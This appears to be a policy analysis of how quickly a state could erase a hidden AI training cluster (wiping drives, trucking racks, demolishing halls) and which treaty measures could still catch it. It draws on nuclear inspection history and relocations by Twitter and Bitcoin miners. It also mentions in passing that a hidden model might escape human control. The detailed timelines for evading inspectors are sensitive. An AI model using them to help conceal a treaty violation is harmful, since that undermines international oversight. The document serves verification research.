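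But nobody can turn a hash back into a model. Inspectors would need the owner to hand over the weights and a record of the training, and would then check that they matched the hash. If the state had erased both, inspectors would know only that the chip had stored something the state could not or would not explain. Shavit argues that refusing to complete these checks would itself indicate guilt. As with a razed site, though, the state might be protecting a lawful military secret.

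*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would issue signed certificates recording how large a job was or how long the chip had been active. If a chip sent its fingerprints or certificates to a trusted computer abroad, demolishing the building would not destroy them.

Most existing chips could not provide such evidence reliably. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers with small budgets have repeatedly defeated the security features of leading companies' chips, and a government could do more. Fixing hardware flaws might mean replacing the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

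### Why a state would keep the chips

The high price of chips also helps inspectors. At $30,000 each, the chips in a 10,000-H100 cluster cost $300 million, and a state under suspicion may struggle to buy more, so it has a strong reason to move them to another building and keep using them. Syria kept its uranium fuel for years after losing the reactor it was made for, and chips can be used in far more places than fuel rods can.

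Few companies can make frontier AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging they need, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. They judge that nobody could currently build a hidden factory for frontier AI chips. Syria, by contrast, made its reactor fuel at home, and no foreign company had a list of the rods. For most states, a complete record of their AI chips would have to begin with a foreign supplier. Supplier records would be less useful against a state whose own companies design or make the chips, because it could falsify them at the source.

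Sales figures already show who owns many of the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research organisation, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or about 78 per cent, to the company that owns them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Fewer chips have been traced to a location. Epoch's separate survey of large data centres identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of them. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the remaining chips, but that around a million might stay unaccounted for, which would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000.

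Inspectors can follow individual chips by serial number. NVIDIA prints a unique number on each board and stores the same number electronically in a form meant to be permanent. If a supplier's invoice links a number to a suspected site and inspectors later find that board in another city, they have good evidence that the state moved equipment. But the number alone does not show where the board has been, and NVIDIA's software can report only the chassis and slot that hold a chip now.

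Shavit proposes a directory that would record the owner of every AI chip from the factory onwards, with random checks that the owner still has it. Baker and colleagues describe a similar chain of custody that would follow chips until their destruction. With such records, even destroyed chips would leave evidence, because the owner would have to explain why they were missing. Under Shavit's proposal, the loss of a large number of chips would lead to an investigation. But as with the uranium missing from an Iranian laboratory's accounts, a gap in the records alone would not show where the chips had gone.

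A directory would be much less useful for chips sold before it existed. Shavit wrote in 2023 that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which governments might be unable to locate. The world now has more than 20 million AI chips, so inspectors would have to reconstruct the history of many more than in 2023. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concludes from the nuclear record that states should set up an incomplete system early and close its gaps later. The strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones.

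Inspectors could learn about a cluster without finding every chip. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* argues that inspecting a single node of a network spread over many sites can expose the whole operation. The same could be true of a dismantled cluster. The serial numbers on one recovered server might lead inspectors to a supplier's invoice, which could list thousands of other chips to look for.

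## How long it would take to erase an AI cluster

A state could destroy most of a cluster's digital records within hours of exposure. It would need days or weeks to remove the chips, and probably months to clear the cooling plant, the building and the grid connection. It could not erase the records and satellite images that other countries hold.

The erasure times below are rough estimates for a site with 100,000 chips. They assume the government can find large crews quickly and work them day and night.

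| Trace | Erasure time | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Digital records on the site | Minutes to 2 days | All drives can be wiped at once, but some wipes fail |
| Copies and notes elsewhere | Days to never | The state may not know where they all are |
| Chips and their racks | 2 days to 3 months | Depends on the number of crews and the care they take |
| Cooling and power equipment | 3 weeks to 6 months | Hundreds of heavy machines that need cranes |
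| Building above ground | 1 to 6 months | Crews have to empty a very large hall first |
| Foundations and buried pipes | Months, or never if left in place | Crews have to dig them out |
| Grid connection | 1 month to 1 year | High-voltage equipment, and lines that other customers may need |
| Records and images held abroad | Never | The state does not control them |

### Digital records

Wiping a cluster is fast because all the drives can erase themselves at the same time. In the standard build of a recent Lenovo AI rack, each of the 18 trays that hold the chips has four 3.84-terabyte data drives and a smaller drive for the operating system. If a drive can overwrite itself at one gigabyte a second, a data drive takes just over an hour, and 1,000 racks take no longer than one. Erasing an encrypted drive by destroying its key takes moments.

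But with so many drives, mistakes are likely. A cluster of 100,000 chips built this way would have about 125,000 drives in its trays, not counting separate storage. If the wipe failed on one in a thousand, about 125 would still be readable. Finding those could take longer than wiping all the others, so the range extends to two days. Erasing backups at other sites and researchers' own notes takes longer still, because someone has to remember they exist.

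### Moving 100,000 chips

At 72 chips to a rack, 100,000 chips fill about 1,390 racks, or 140 truckloads of ten racks each. If each rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, as was typical of an earlier generation, the total is about 1,900 tonnes. Suppose a crew takes two hours to disconnect a rack and load it onto a truck. Twenty crews working in shifts around the clock would then fill a truck every hour and finish in about six days.

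NVIDIA's current system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, also has 72 chips per rack, so the number of racks stays the same, but each rack is heavier. The server maker HPE lists the previous generation at 3,300 pounds (1.5 tonnes) with its coolant, and Particle.news' *Nvidia Details Vera Rubin AI Rack With 10x Performance-Per-Watt* puts the new one at nearly two tons. If those are US tons, the total weight rises to about 2,500 tonnes. A large truck could still reasonably carry ten racks, so the extra weight hardly changes the schedule.

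Including other equipment raises the estimate more. NVIDIA describes a full installation, which it calls a pod, as 40 racks for 1,152 chips. Only 16 of those racks hold the chips, and the rest hold equipment such as ordinary processors, storage and network switches. At that ratio, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 3,470 racks and need nearly 350 truckloads. A cluster built only for training might need fewer racks, but it would need at least 1,390 to hold the chips.

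The assumption of two hours a rack is harder to check, because companies publish times for installing racks but seldom for removing them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, NVIDIA says a Vera Rubin rack is switched on 47 minutes after the truck arrives. That presumably assumes a hall with power, pipes and cables ready. Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters* says a two-person crew needs 2.8 hours on average to install the optical fibre alone for one rack of the previous generation, and 7.5 hours if it has to make up the cables on site. Unplugging fibre is quicker than installing it, and most of the thousands of cables in such a rack can stay inside it during a move.

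Coolant could slow the work. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment* lists 200 litres of coolant for one system's cooling loop, which would be about 280,000 litres for 1,390 racks. Even for work on single trays, Lenovo asks customers to have coolant containers, a pump, an air compressor and shipping cartons ready. Eight hours is a reasonable guess for how long a crew would need to drain a rack, seal it and pack it well enough for the chips to work again.

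| Time per rack | 1,390 racks, 20 crews | 1,390 racks, 5 crews | 3,470 racks, 20 crews | 3,470 racks, 5 crews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 minutes | 2 days | 9 days | 6 days | 23 days |
| 2 hours | 6 days | 23 days | 14 days | 58 days |
| 8 hours | 23 days | 93 days | 58 days | 231 days |

The fastest case is probably too fast for most buildings, because twenty crews working at that speed would move a rack out every two and a half minutes and would soon be waiting for each other at the loading bays. The slowest cases apply to an owner who is in no hurry or who cannot let many people see the site.

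A smaller cluster could be removed within a day. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows five megawatts for every 1,152 chips, so a ten-megawatt site could house about 2,300 chips in 32 racks. Four crews taking two hours a rack would remove those in 16 hours. Ten megawatts is also about the smallest size at which a data centre can be reliably identified in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a program for classifying such images recognised every data centre above ten megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

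### Twitter's Sacramento data centre

The best-documented hurried move of a large computer hall was in December 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter. Techdirt's *The Batshit Crazy Story Of The Day Elon Musk Decided To Personally* quotes the account in Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk. Twitter rented a room in Sacramento with about 5,200 racks, each weighing about 2,500 pounds (1.1 tonnes). A manager told Musk that the company would need at least six to nine months to leave safely. Musk allowed 90 days, then flew to Sacramento with relatives and colleagues and began unplugging racks himself.

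The team had loaded four racks when NTT, the company that ran the building, ordered it to stop. It carried on with a cheap removal firm and moved more than 700 racks in three days, according to Business Insider, while the rest followed in January. (Business Insider says the room contained 5,200 computers, which must be too low, since 700 racks of 30 computers would already hold 21,000.)

At about 233 racks a day, removing 1,390 racks would take six days, the same as in the worked example. If the remaining 4,500 racks all left during January, that month's average was about 145 a day, and removing 1,390 would take just under ten days. The match with the worked example supports its estimate for racks that need little preparation. But Twitter's racks held ordinary servers, presumably cooled by air, that didn't have to be drained, and each rack weighed about 40 per cent less than a Vera Rubin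 rack.

Twitter was also supposed to wipe users' data from the drives before the move, but the people moving the racks learned this only after unplugging them, and the wiping software was not working anyway. They padlocked the trucks and sent the racks to Portland, Oregon, with the data still on them. A state in a similar rush could clear the hall but leave evidence on readable drives in a warehouse.

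Twitter's service also suffered. In March 2023 Musk said that Twitter's software had contained 70,000 references to Sacramento that nobody had told him about. The next month, according to Fortune, he told the BBC that the shutdown had been "quite catastrophic". Such disruption would matter less to a state abandoning a secret training project than to one whose army or ministries depended on the cluster every day.

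The hall remained after the racks were removed. By June 2023 Tesla, another of Musk's companies, had taken space in the same NTT data centre, according to The Real Deal. An inspector who visited after the racks left and before Tesla arrived would have found power, cooling and floor space for thousands of racks.

### The Bitcoin miners' departure from China

China's Bitcoin miners, who run specialised computers that earn new coins by solving puzzles, had to move in 2021 after a government crackdown. Outsiders can estimate the Bitcoin network's total computing power. *The Great Mining Migration* (DSHR's Blog, 2021), which uses figures from the University of Cambridge, reports that China's share fell from 44 per cent in May to zero in July. Cambridge Judge Business School wrote that the share had in effect disappeared "overnight".

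These figures show how quickly owners can switch machines off or make them seem to be somewhere else, but not how quickly the machines left. A Financial Times investigation published that November, cited by fDi Intelligence, found that 14 of the largest mining companies had moved more than two million machines out of China since June. *Bitcoin Mining Leaves China* (Duan and Cheng, 2021) describes a move that the industry had expected to take five years but completed in a few months, with some machines travelling by air.

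Feng reported in the South China Morning Post in 2022 that, by lawyers' estimates, as many as two million machines were still stuck in Sichuan province months after the shutdown. Their owners were losing millions of dollars while they looked for export routes that would avoid tariffs. A government moving its own chips within its borders would not have to clear customs, so its delays should be shorter, but it would face similar delays if it tried to send the chips to an ally.

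Preparation made a large difference. The mining company Bit Digital had been moving machines since October 2020. Its largest quarterly shipment to the United States was 14,500 machines in the second quarter of 2021, or about 160 a day, according to Blockworks' *Bit Digital Cashes in on Chinese Mining Exodus*. The Wall Street Journal's *Cryptocurrency Companies Are Leaving China in ‘Great Mining Migration’* (2021) reports that the crackdown caught other miners off guard.

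Restarting took longer than stopping. The network lost more than half its computing power and in mid-October was still about 15 per cent below its peak. Some owners never restarted. The Block's *Bitcoin, Ethereum hash rates start recovering as Chinese miners redeploy overseas* reports that miners of another currency, Ethereum, sold their graphics chips on the second-hand market. Inspectors would find it much harder to reconstruct what a cluster had been if its owner had sold the chips in small lots than if the chips were in a single warehouse.

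A mining machine is a small box that one person can carry, so the exodus is weak evidence of how fast crews could empty a hall of liquid-cooled racks. It is better evidence of what happens after the hardware has been trucked away.

### AI hardware in 2025 and 2026

No detailed public account appears to exist of a large AI cluster being emptied or relocated in 2025 or 2026, so nobody can yet check the estimate against AI hardware. The industry is only beginning to plan for removal. *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a conference talk by Linda Li of Re-Teck, who argued that operators should plan what will happen to AI hardware after its first use before they install it. Commercial operators that have not done this may well need more than two hours a rack for their first large removals.

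Thefts have shown that AI data-centre components are portable. *Thieves Are Making a Fortune Heisting AI Data Center Equipment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports experts' estimates that criminals have stolen more than $100 million worth of them since June 2026. That would buy about 3,300 H100 chips at $30,000 each. A state that wants to leave nothing behind would also have to move the parts that are harder to carry, which thieves can leave.

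### Cooling, building and grid connection

A site with 100,000 chips would need about 430 megawatts, based on Supermicro's figure of five megawatts for 1,152 chips. Supermicro's design uses one-megawatt cooling towers, so the site might have more than 400 of them. If five crane teams each took down four towers a day, the job would take about three weeks. It could take months with fewer cranes, or if the transformers and switchgear had to be saved for use elsewhere.

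Newer sites may have less cooling equipment to remove. NVIDIA told Tom's Hardware that its Vera Rubin racks can run on coolant as warm as 45 degrees Celsius, which would let operators do without chillers. The site would still need outdoor equipment to get rid of the same amount of heat.

Koopmanschap and Barten allow about 2,000 square metres for ten megawatts. At that density, a 430-megawatt data centre would occupy 86,000 square metres, or about twelve football pitches, though denser racks could reduce this considerably. Syria cleared al-Kibar in seven weeks, Iran cleared Mojdeh in about six, and Lavizan-Shian took at most sixteen. Bombs had already partly demolished the first two. Clearing an intact data centre might take one to six months, but that is a guess based on these few smaller sites.

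In Syria's seven weeks, twenty crews could drain, pack and remove 1,390 racks at eight hours each and then take down the cooling towers, but they would have only about four days left to demolish the building. If they rushed the racks out in six days and spent three weeks on the towers, they would have three weeks for demolition, still less than either Syria or Iran needed. A state would be more likely to keep the hall and reuse it, unless it was willing to spend two or three months on the whole job. Even after two or three months, foundations and buried pipes would remain in the ground, as the cooling infrastructure did at al-Kibar, unless crews dug them out.

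The grid connection is the slowest part of the site to remove. A load of 430 megawatts needs its own substation and high-voltage lines, which may also supply other customers. Engineers would have to reroute or disconnect the lines before taking them down, and scars along the route could stay visible for years. A site could have its own power station instead, but the station would be at least as conspicuous as the data centre.

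### Records held abroad

A state cannot control how long records held abroad survive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) lists the documents that a legal export of AI chips from the United States leaves behind, including invoices, purchase orders, end-use statements, bills of lading, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. The exporter or its freight agent must also file the shipment's details electronically before the goods leave, and three US agencies can consult these filings.

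These records last as long as their holders keep them, but they may have been incomplete from the start. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of export document checks alone as low, since buyers can forge papers or use other companies to hide their identity. The records also show how much a customer has received over the years, but not what was in a particular hall on a particular day. Chips often pass through distributors and many small resellers, and tracing them that far may require access to foreign companies' books. An inspector could quickly learn that a country had bought 100,000 chips and still need months to connect them to the demolished site.

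### What inspectors would find on days 2, 10 and 100

Suppose the clean-up begins as soon as the site is exposed, with twenty crews each taking two hours a rack. They clear the racks first, then the cooling towers, then the building.

| | Day 2 | Day 10 | Day 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital records on the site | Any drives the wipe missed | Almost nothing | Nothing |
| Racks with chips | About 910 of 1,390 | None | None |
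| Cooling towers | All | About 350 of 430 | None |
| Building | Standing | Standing | Probably gone |
| Foundations and buried pipes | Intact | Intact | Intact unless dug out |
| Grid connection | Intact | Intact | Partly removed |
| Foreign records, images, witnesses | Available | Available | Available |

On day 2 the inspectors would still find about 65,000 chips, with serial numbers and permanent records of how long they had run. The logs that could best show what the cluster had computed would probably be gone. On day 10 the inspectors could measure the hall, the pipes and the power supply to estimate how large the cluster had been, but the chips would no longer be there. By day 100 they might find bare ground, much as the IAEA's inspectors did at Lavizan-Shian.

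A slower clean-up would help inspectors considerably. If twenty crews each took eight hours a rack, about 1,270 racks would remain on day 2, 790 on day 10 and none on day 100. With five crews working at that pace, about 1,240 would remain on day 10. A government caught by surprise would also lose time finding trucks and people it trusted. One that expected exposure could start early, as Bit Digital did, and an inspector who arrived on day 2 might find only what the table lists for day 10.

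Racks that remain at a site may not be the original ones. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which US prosecutors accuse three men connected with Supermicro of conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for the missing machines during an inspection. Inspectors would need to test the equipment as well as count it.

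Access on day 100 would be early compared with the nuclear cases. Of the sites in Syria and Iran that inspectors eventually sampled, the Kalaye workshop was the only one they could enter within 100 days of its exposure.

By then, the chips might be running again somewhere else. Introl says that flushing the cooling system for one rack takes 12 to 16 hours at installation, so twenty crews, each working on one rack at a time, would need five to seven weeks to flush 1,390 racks. The new site would need as much power and cooling as the old one, unless the state split the chips between several places. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that large data centres could be found within days or weeks, so a state that reinstalled its chips in one large hall could soon be exposed again.

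## Whether fast erasure would defeat an agreement on AI

If a government can clear out a cluster before inspectors reach it, limits on AI may seem pointless. The sceptical argument has four steps:

1. A state can empty a cluster within days of exposure.
2. Inspectors will arrive later than that.
3. What remains cannot prove that the state broke the agreement.
4. A state can therefore break the agreement and escape proof.

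Most published studies make only part of this argument. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into monitoring declared chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones, and they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first.

### The argument at its strongest

The argument is harder to answer if the state acquired its chips before any agreement existed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, or roughly a third of the country's computing power. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 of these, so more than half may have left no public trace. Companies presumably hold most of the smuggled chips, and a government could order them to declare what they have. If it meant to cheat, it could instead take over some of the chips and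 leave them off its own declaration.

It might then finish training before anyone suspected it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Other proposals set the limit as high as 10²⁷. At the speed the MIRI draft assumes, a cluster would reach these limits in the following times:

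| Limit (operations) | 100,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 3 hours | 28 hours | 12 days |
| 10²⁵ | 28 hours | 12 days | 116 days |
| 10²⁷ | 116 days | 3 years | 32 years |

Under the lowest limit on training, a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips could break the agreement in little more than a day. The state could then copy the weights, wipe the logs and start removing the equipment. Syria lost its reactor and had only the wreckage to hide, but this state would still have the trained model. Daley (2026) writes in *Proving the Negative* that monitors have "information, not a warning" if they detect a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model.

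Using the model would also take chips, but perhaps not many. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each needs the memory of at least 25 H100s. If the state compressed each weight to half a byte, seven would be enough.

### Where the chips would go

A state that empties a data hall still has to store the chips, as Syria stored its reactor fuel, or run them somewhere that analysts may notice.

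Moving the chips would also interrupt any training under way. Suppose the limit is 10²⁷ operations and a cluster of 100,000 chips comes under suspicion after 30 days, with 86 days of training left. If crews take six days to remove the racks and five to seven weeks to flush the cooling system at a new site, training stops for six to eight weeks. The state could then resume from a saved copy, but other governments would have those weeks to look for the new site.

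A run that just exceeds the lowest limit would end too soon for this to help, but it would also be the least worrying violation. MIRI's researchers set that limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they expected models trained at that scale, with 2025 methods, to be safe. A run a hundred times larger would take 10,000 chips about 116 days.

Instead of building a second large hall, the state could split the chips among many sites too small for satellites to identify reliably. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner actively hiding a site could conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger number would be difficult to hide. A state might also put a cluster on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether heat, sound or images would reveal one there, a question it says nobody had seriously investigated.

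Satellites may record the removal itself, as they recorded the emptying of Turquzabad. A picture of trucks would not show what they carried, but it would date the move and give inspectors something specific to ask about. This works best if somebody was already watching the site. Epoch AI maps data centres from satellite images, but 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI is less likely to notice the many sites below 100 megawatts. Even when it understands a building well, it may not know who uses the computers inside.

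### What inspectors would have to prove

Whether the remains can prove a violation depends on what the agreement forbids. If it bans only certain training runs, inspectors need evidence of what the cluster computed, which is the evidence a state can erase fastest. The MIRI draft would also ban any undeclared cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Inspectors would then only have to show that such a cluster had existed. Serial numbers or invoices linking AI chips to the building might be enough. Similarly, the IAEA had to show that Syria had failed to declare a reactor, but not what Syria meant to do with the plutonium.

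Suppliers, banks and witnesses hold much of this evidence, and the state cannot take it back. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors could spot-check chip makers' sales records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests tracing covert projects' spending on chips and other components, and estimates that governments could set this up within a year. Smuggled chips are the weak point, because their paperwork may be forged.

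Governments can also act on less than proof. Under the MIRI draft, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If the treaty's executive council then finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. The aim is to raise the alarm while a response can still make a difference, even if the evidence is not yet conclusive.

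How much doubt governments will accept is a political choice. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from seismologists. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. Governments that act on suspicion can also be badly wrong, as the United States was about Iraq in 2003.

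### The sceptics' reply

Sceptics can answer that suspicion achieved little in Syria. The fuel stayed hidden for almost nineteen years after the bombing, until a new government disclosed it. The IAEA has had no similar disclosure from Iran.

The long delay did limited harm in Syria because the fuel could not produce plutonium without a reactor. A trained model is ready to use, and a dangerous one could do harm within months, so inspectors who took even a year to find it might be too late.

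The best-known answer to whether fast erasure would defeat an agreement comes from Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an agreement between the United States and China. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that it is still substantially uncertain about how covert projects would develop.

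One and a half per cent of today's 20.2 million frontier AI chips is about 300,000 chips. If each were as fast as an H100, together they could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 38 days. That would break all the proposed limits, even if the hidden project never caught up with the monitored ones.

The MIRI draft therefore measures the danger by the number of unmonitored chips, not by their share of the total. It also cites a historical trend in which the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, after three years a hidden cluster could do what once required 27 times as many chips. This is why the draft would restrict research as well as chips. Scher lists 28 possible ways to check such restrictions, but ranks them by informal judgement.

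The disagreement comes from different views of why a hidden model would be dangerous. If the worry is that one country will overtake the others militarily, a secret project that falls further behind each year is tolerable. If a model above some level could help to make a biological weapon or escape human control, a single hidden project that reaches that level is dangerous even if other projects are far ahead.

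Researchers are more confident about declared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Baker and colleagues agree that states could eventually become confident in verification, but expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until these improve substantially.

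### Chip registers and continuous monitoring

Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a register of chip locations. Under the MIRI draft, each state would have 120 days to list its clusters, including the type, number and location of the chips and, where available, their serial numbers. It would have to update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. A state that emptied a declared hall overnight would therefore be in breach, whatever the chips had been used for.

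Registers would probably have changed nothing at al-Kibar. The closest nuclear equivalent to a register is a state's account of its uranium, and Syria had left the reactor's uranium out of its account. A register might have helped at Lavizan-Shian if it had covered the Physics Research Centre's equipment, but Iran would have had to fill it in honestly, and in 2004 it refused to provide a list of that equipment.

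Continuous monitoring is easier to judge because two rival governments have tried it. Thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left to make sure none carried a banned missile (Uppsala University, 2026). Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Guards at a data centre's gate could stop racks from leaving in the same way, but they would struggle to stop a pocket-sized drive.

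Monitors would therefore need records that the owner can't quietly erase. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that a data centre commit to records of its work in advance, so that inspectors can later check a random sample. The records could show which hardware ran each step of a model and when. An owner who had wiped them would fail the check. Inspectors could also confirm that a site ran only approved models, which would make it harder to use copied weights there. *If you can't trust then verify* calls the design a draft proposal and says many pieces still need extensive work.

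Such monitoring would not have helped at al-Kibar or Lavizan-Shian, because neither site was declared. It may also put governments off. Daley points out that the same data centre may serve companies, spies and the army, so a monitor who measures its work may learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. States will then restrict what monitors see, which leaves more doubt, and opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand more access.

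### Rapid access and a duty to leave the site untouched

Under the MIRI draft, a state would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision. During that time, another state's officials could watch the site and inspect vehicles and people leaving it. In the example of a 100,000-chip site, about two-thirds of the racks would still be there on day 2, so this rule could preserve much of the physical evidence.

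The draft's weak point is that all members of the council must agree to an inspection before the 24 hours begin. The first two members are the United States and China, so each could apparently block an inspection of itself. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI modelled these inspections, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years.

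A 24-hour rule would have let inspectors see the wreckage at al-Kibar only if other governments had shared their information at once. The rule could have brought inspectors to Lavizan-Shian before the demolition, but the only public allegation at the time concerned biological weapons, which were outside the IAEA's remit.

An agreement could require a state to stop moving equipment, altering buildings and erasing records at a site from the time inspectors named it until they visited. This would partly protect the evidence before the visit. The rule would need exceptions for rescue work and clearing unexploded bombs, perhaps with cameras running. It should also lapse if the inspectors did not come promptly, because otherwise a rival could close a factory for months merely by accusing its owner.

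The MIRI draft contains parts of this duty. It would bar states from destroying chips without oversight and from deliberately hiding activity from satellites, which might cover what Syria did when it hid parts of the wreck. But its rules on chips and inspections would not stop a state from demolishing an empty hall or wiping its drives. A ban on wiping drives would be hard to enforce unless copies existed elsewhere, because satellites cannot detect it.

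If the duty began with the IAEA's request, it would have come too late for the main buildings at both nuclear sites. It could still have helped at the three locations related to al-Kibar, where containers were removed after the request. In Iran it could have applied to the rubble from Lavizan-Shian, wherever the trucks had taken it. The clearest example is Marivan, where Iran kept working for months after the IAEA asked it to stop. If the duty had been binding, satellite images of that work would have proved a breach.

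### Presumptions and informants

An agreement could go further and presume that a state has committed a violation if it demolishes a suspected site. Baker and colleagues say that states could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a real violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or could make the refusal a violation in itself. The second option is safer because it penalises the state for something outsiders can observe, so they don't have to guess what the building held. It also gives an innocent state a reason to keep the debris.

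Under a rule like this, Syria would have been in breach once it refused to show the debris from al-Kibar, perhaps two or three years before the IAEA board's finding in 2011. That finding did not open the related locations to inspectors, and an earlier one might not have either. Iran would have been in breach when it refused to let inspectors sample the rubble from Lavizan-Shian, whatever the truth about the uranium disc. Neither breach would have shown what material survived, and the mistaken presumption that Iraq still had anthrax is a good reason not to let the rule presume that any did.

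Informants can describe what was at a site after it has been emptied. The MIRI draft would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and their families from retaliation, cancel secrecy agreements that stopped them from reporting, and require states to offer them asylum. It leaves open whether to pay them, since some governments might see payment as a bribe to betray the country. Baker and colleagues consider such programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but say their success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal those people are.

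This measure might have made the most difference in Syria. One credible informant among the people who built the walls that hid the fuel could have given the IAEA an address years before 2026, though not permission to enter. At Lavizan-Shian, the public allegation did not give the agency a reason to visit, but an informant from the site could have provided one before the demolition by describing the nuclear work there.

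### Which measures states have tested

| Measure | Experience outside AI | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | States have exchanged lists of nuclear weapons and ships | Proposed in several draft agreements |
| Continuous monitoring | Thirteen years at missile plants | Draft designs, with parts still to develop |
| Rapid access | Hundreds of inspections in the first years of START I, a 1991 nuclear arms treaty | Proposed; the MIRI draft needs the council's consent |
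| Duty to leave a site untouched | Requests to stop work, as at Marivan | Parts of it in the MIRI draft |
| Presumption after demolition | Findings of non-compliance for failure to cooperate | A suggestion |
| Protection for informants | Asylum for defectors and visas for Soviet scientists | Could start soon; no treaty provides it |

The record of nuclear inspections is encouraging but limited. Baker's 2023 history, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, finds no known major failure in the strongest inspection systems for three kinds of nuclear treaty, although earlier, weaker systems had missed serious violations. The strongest systems had faced at most a few known attempts to cheat, and the number of undetected attempts is unknown.

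None of this experience tests whether inspectors could catch a state emptying a hidden cluster. Daley proposes that governments, laboratories and chip makers start joint trials before they negotiate, to measure what each method detects, how quickly it gives warning and which secrets it reveals. Similar work for the nuclear test ban took scientists two decades. Daley thinks AI will require much shorter rounds of testing, and suggests countries could begin with separate or unofficial exercises.
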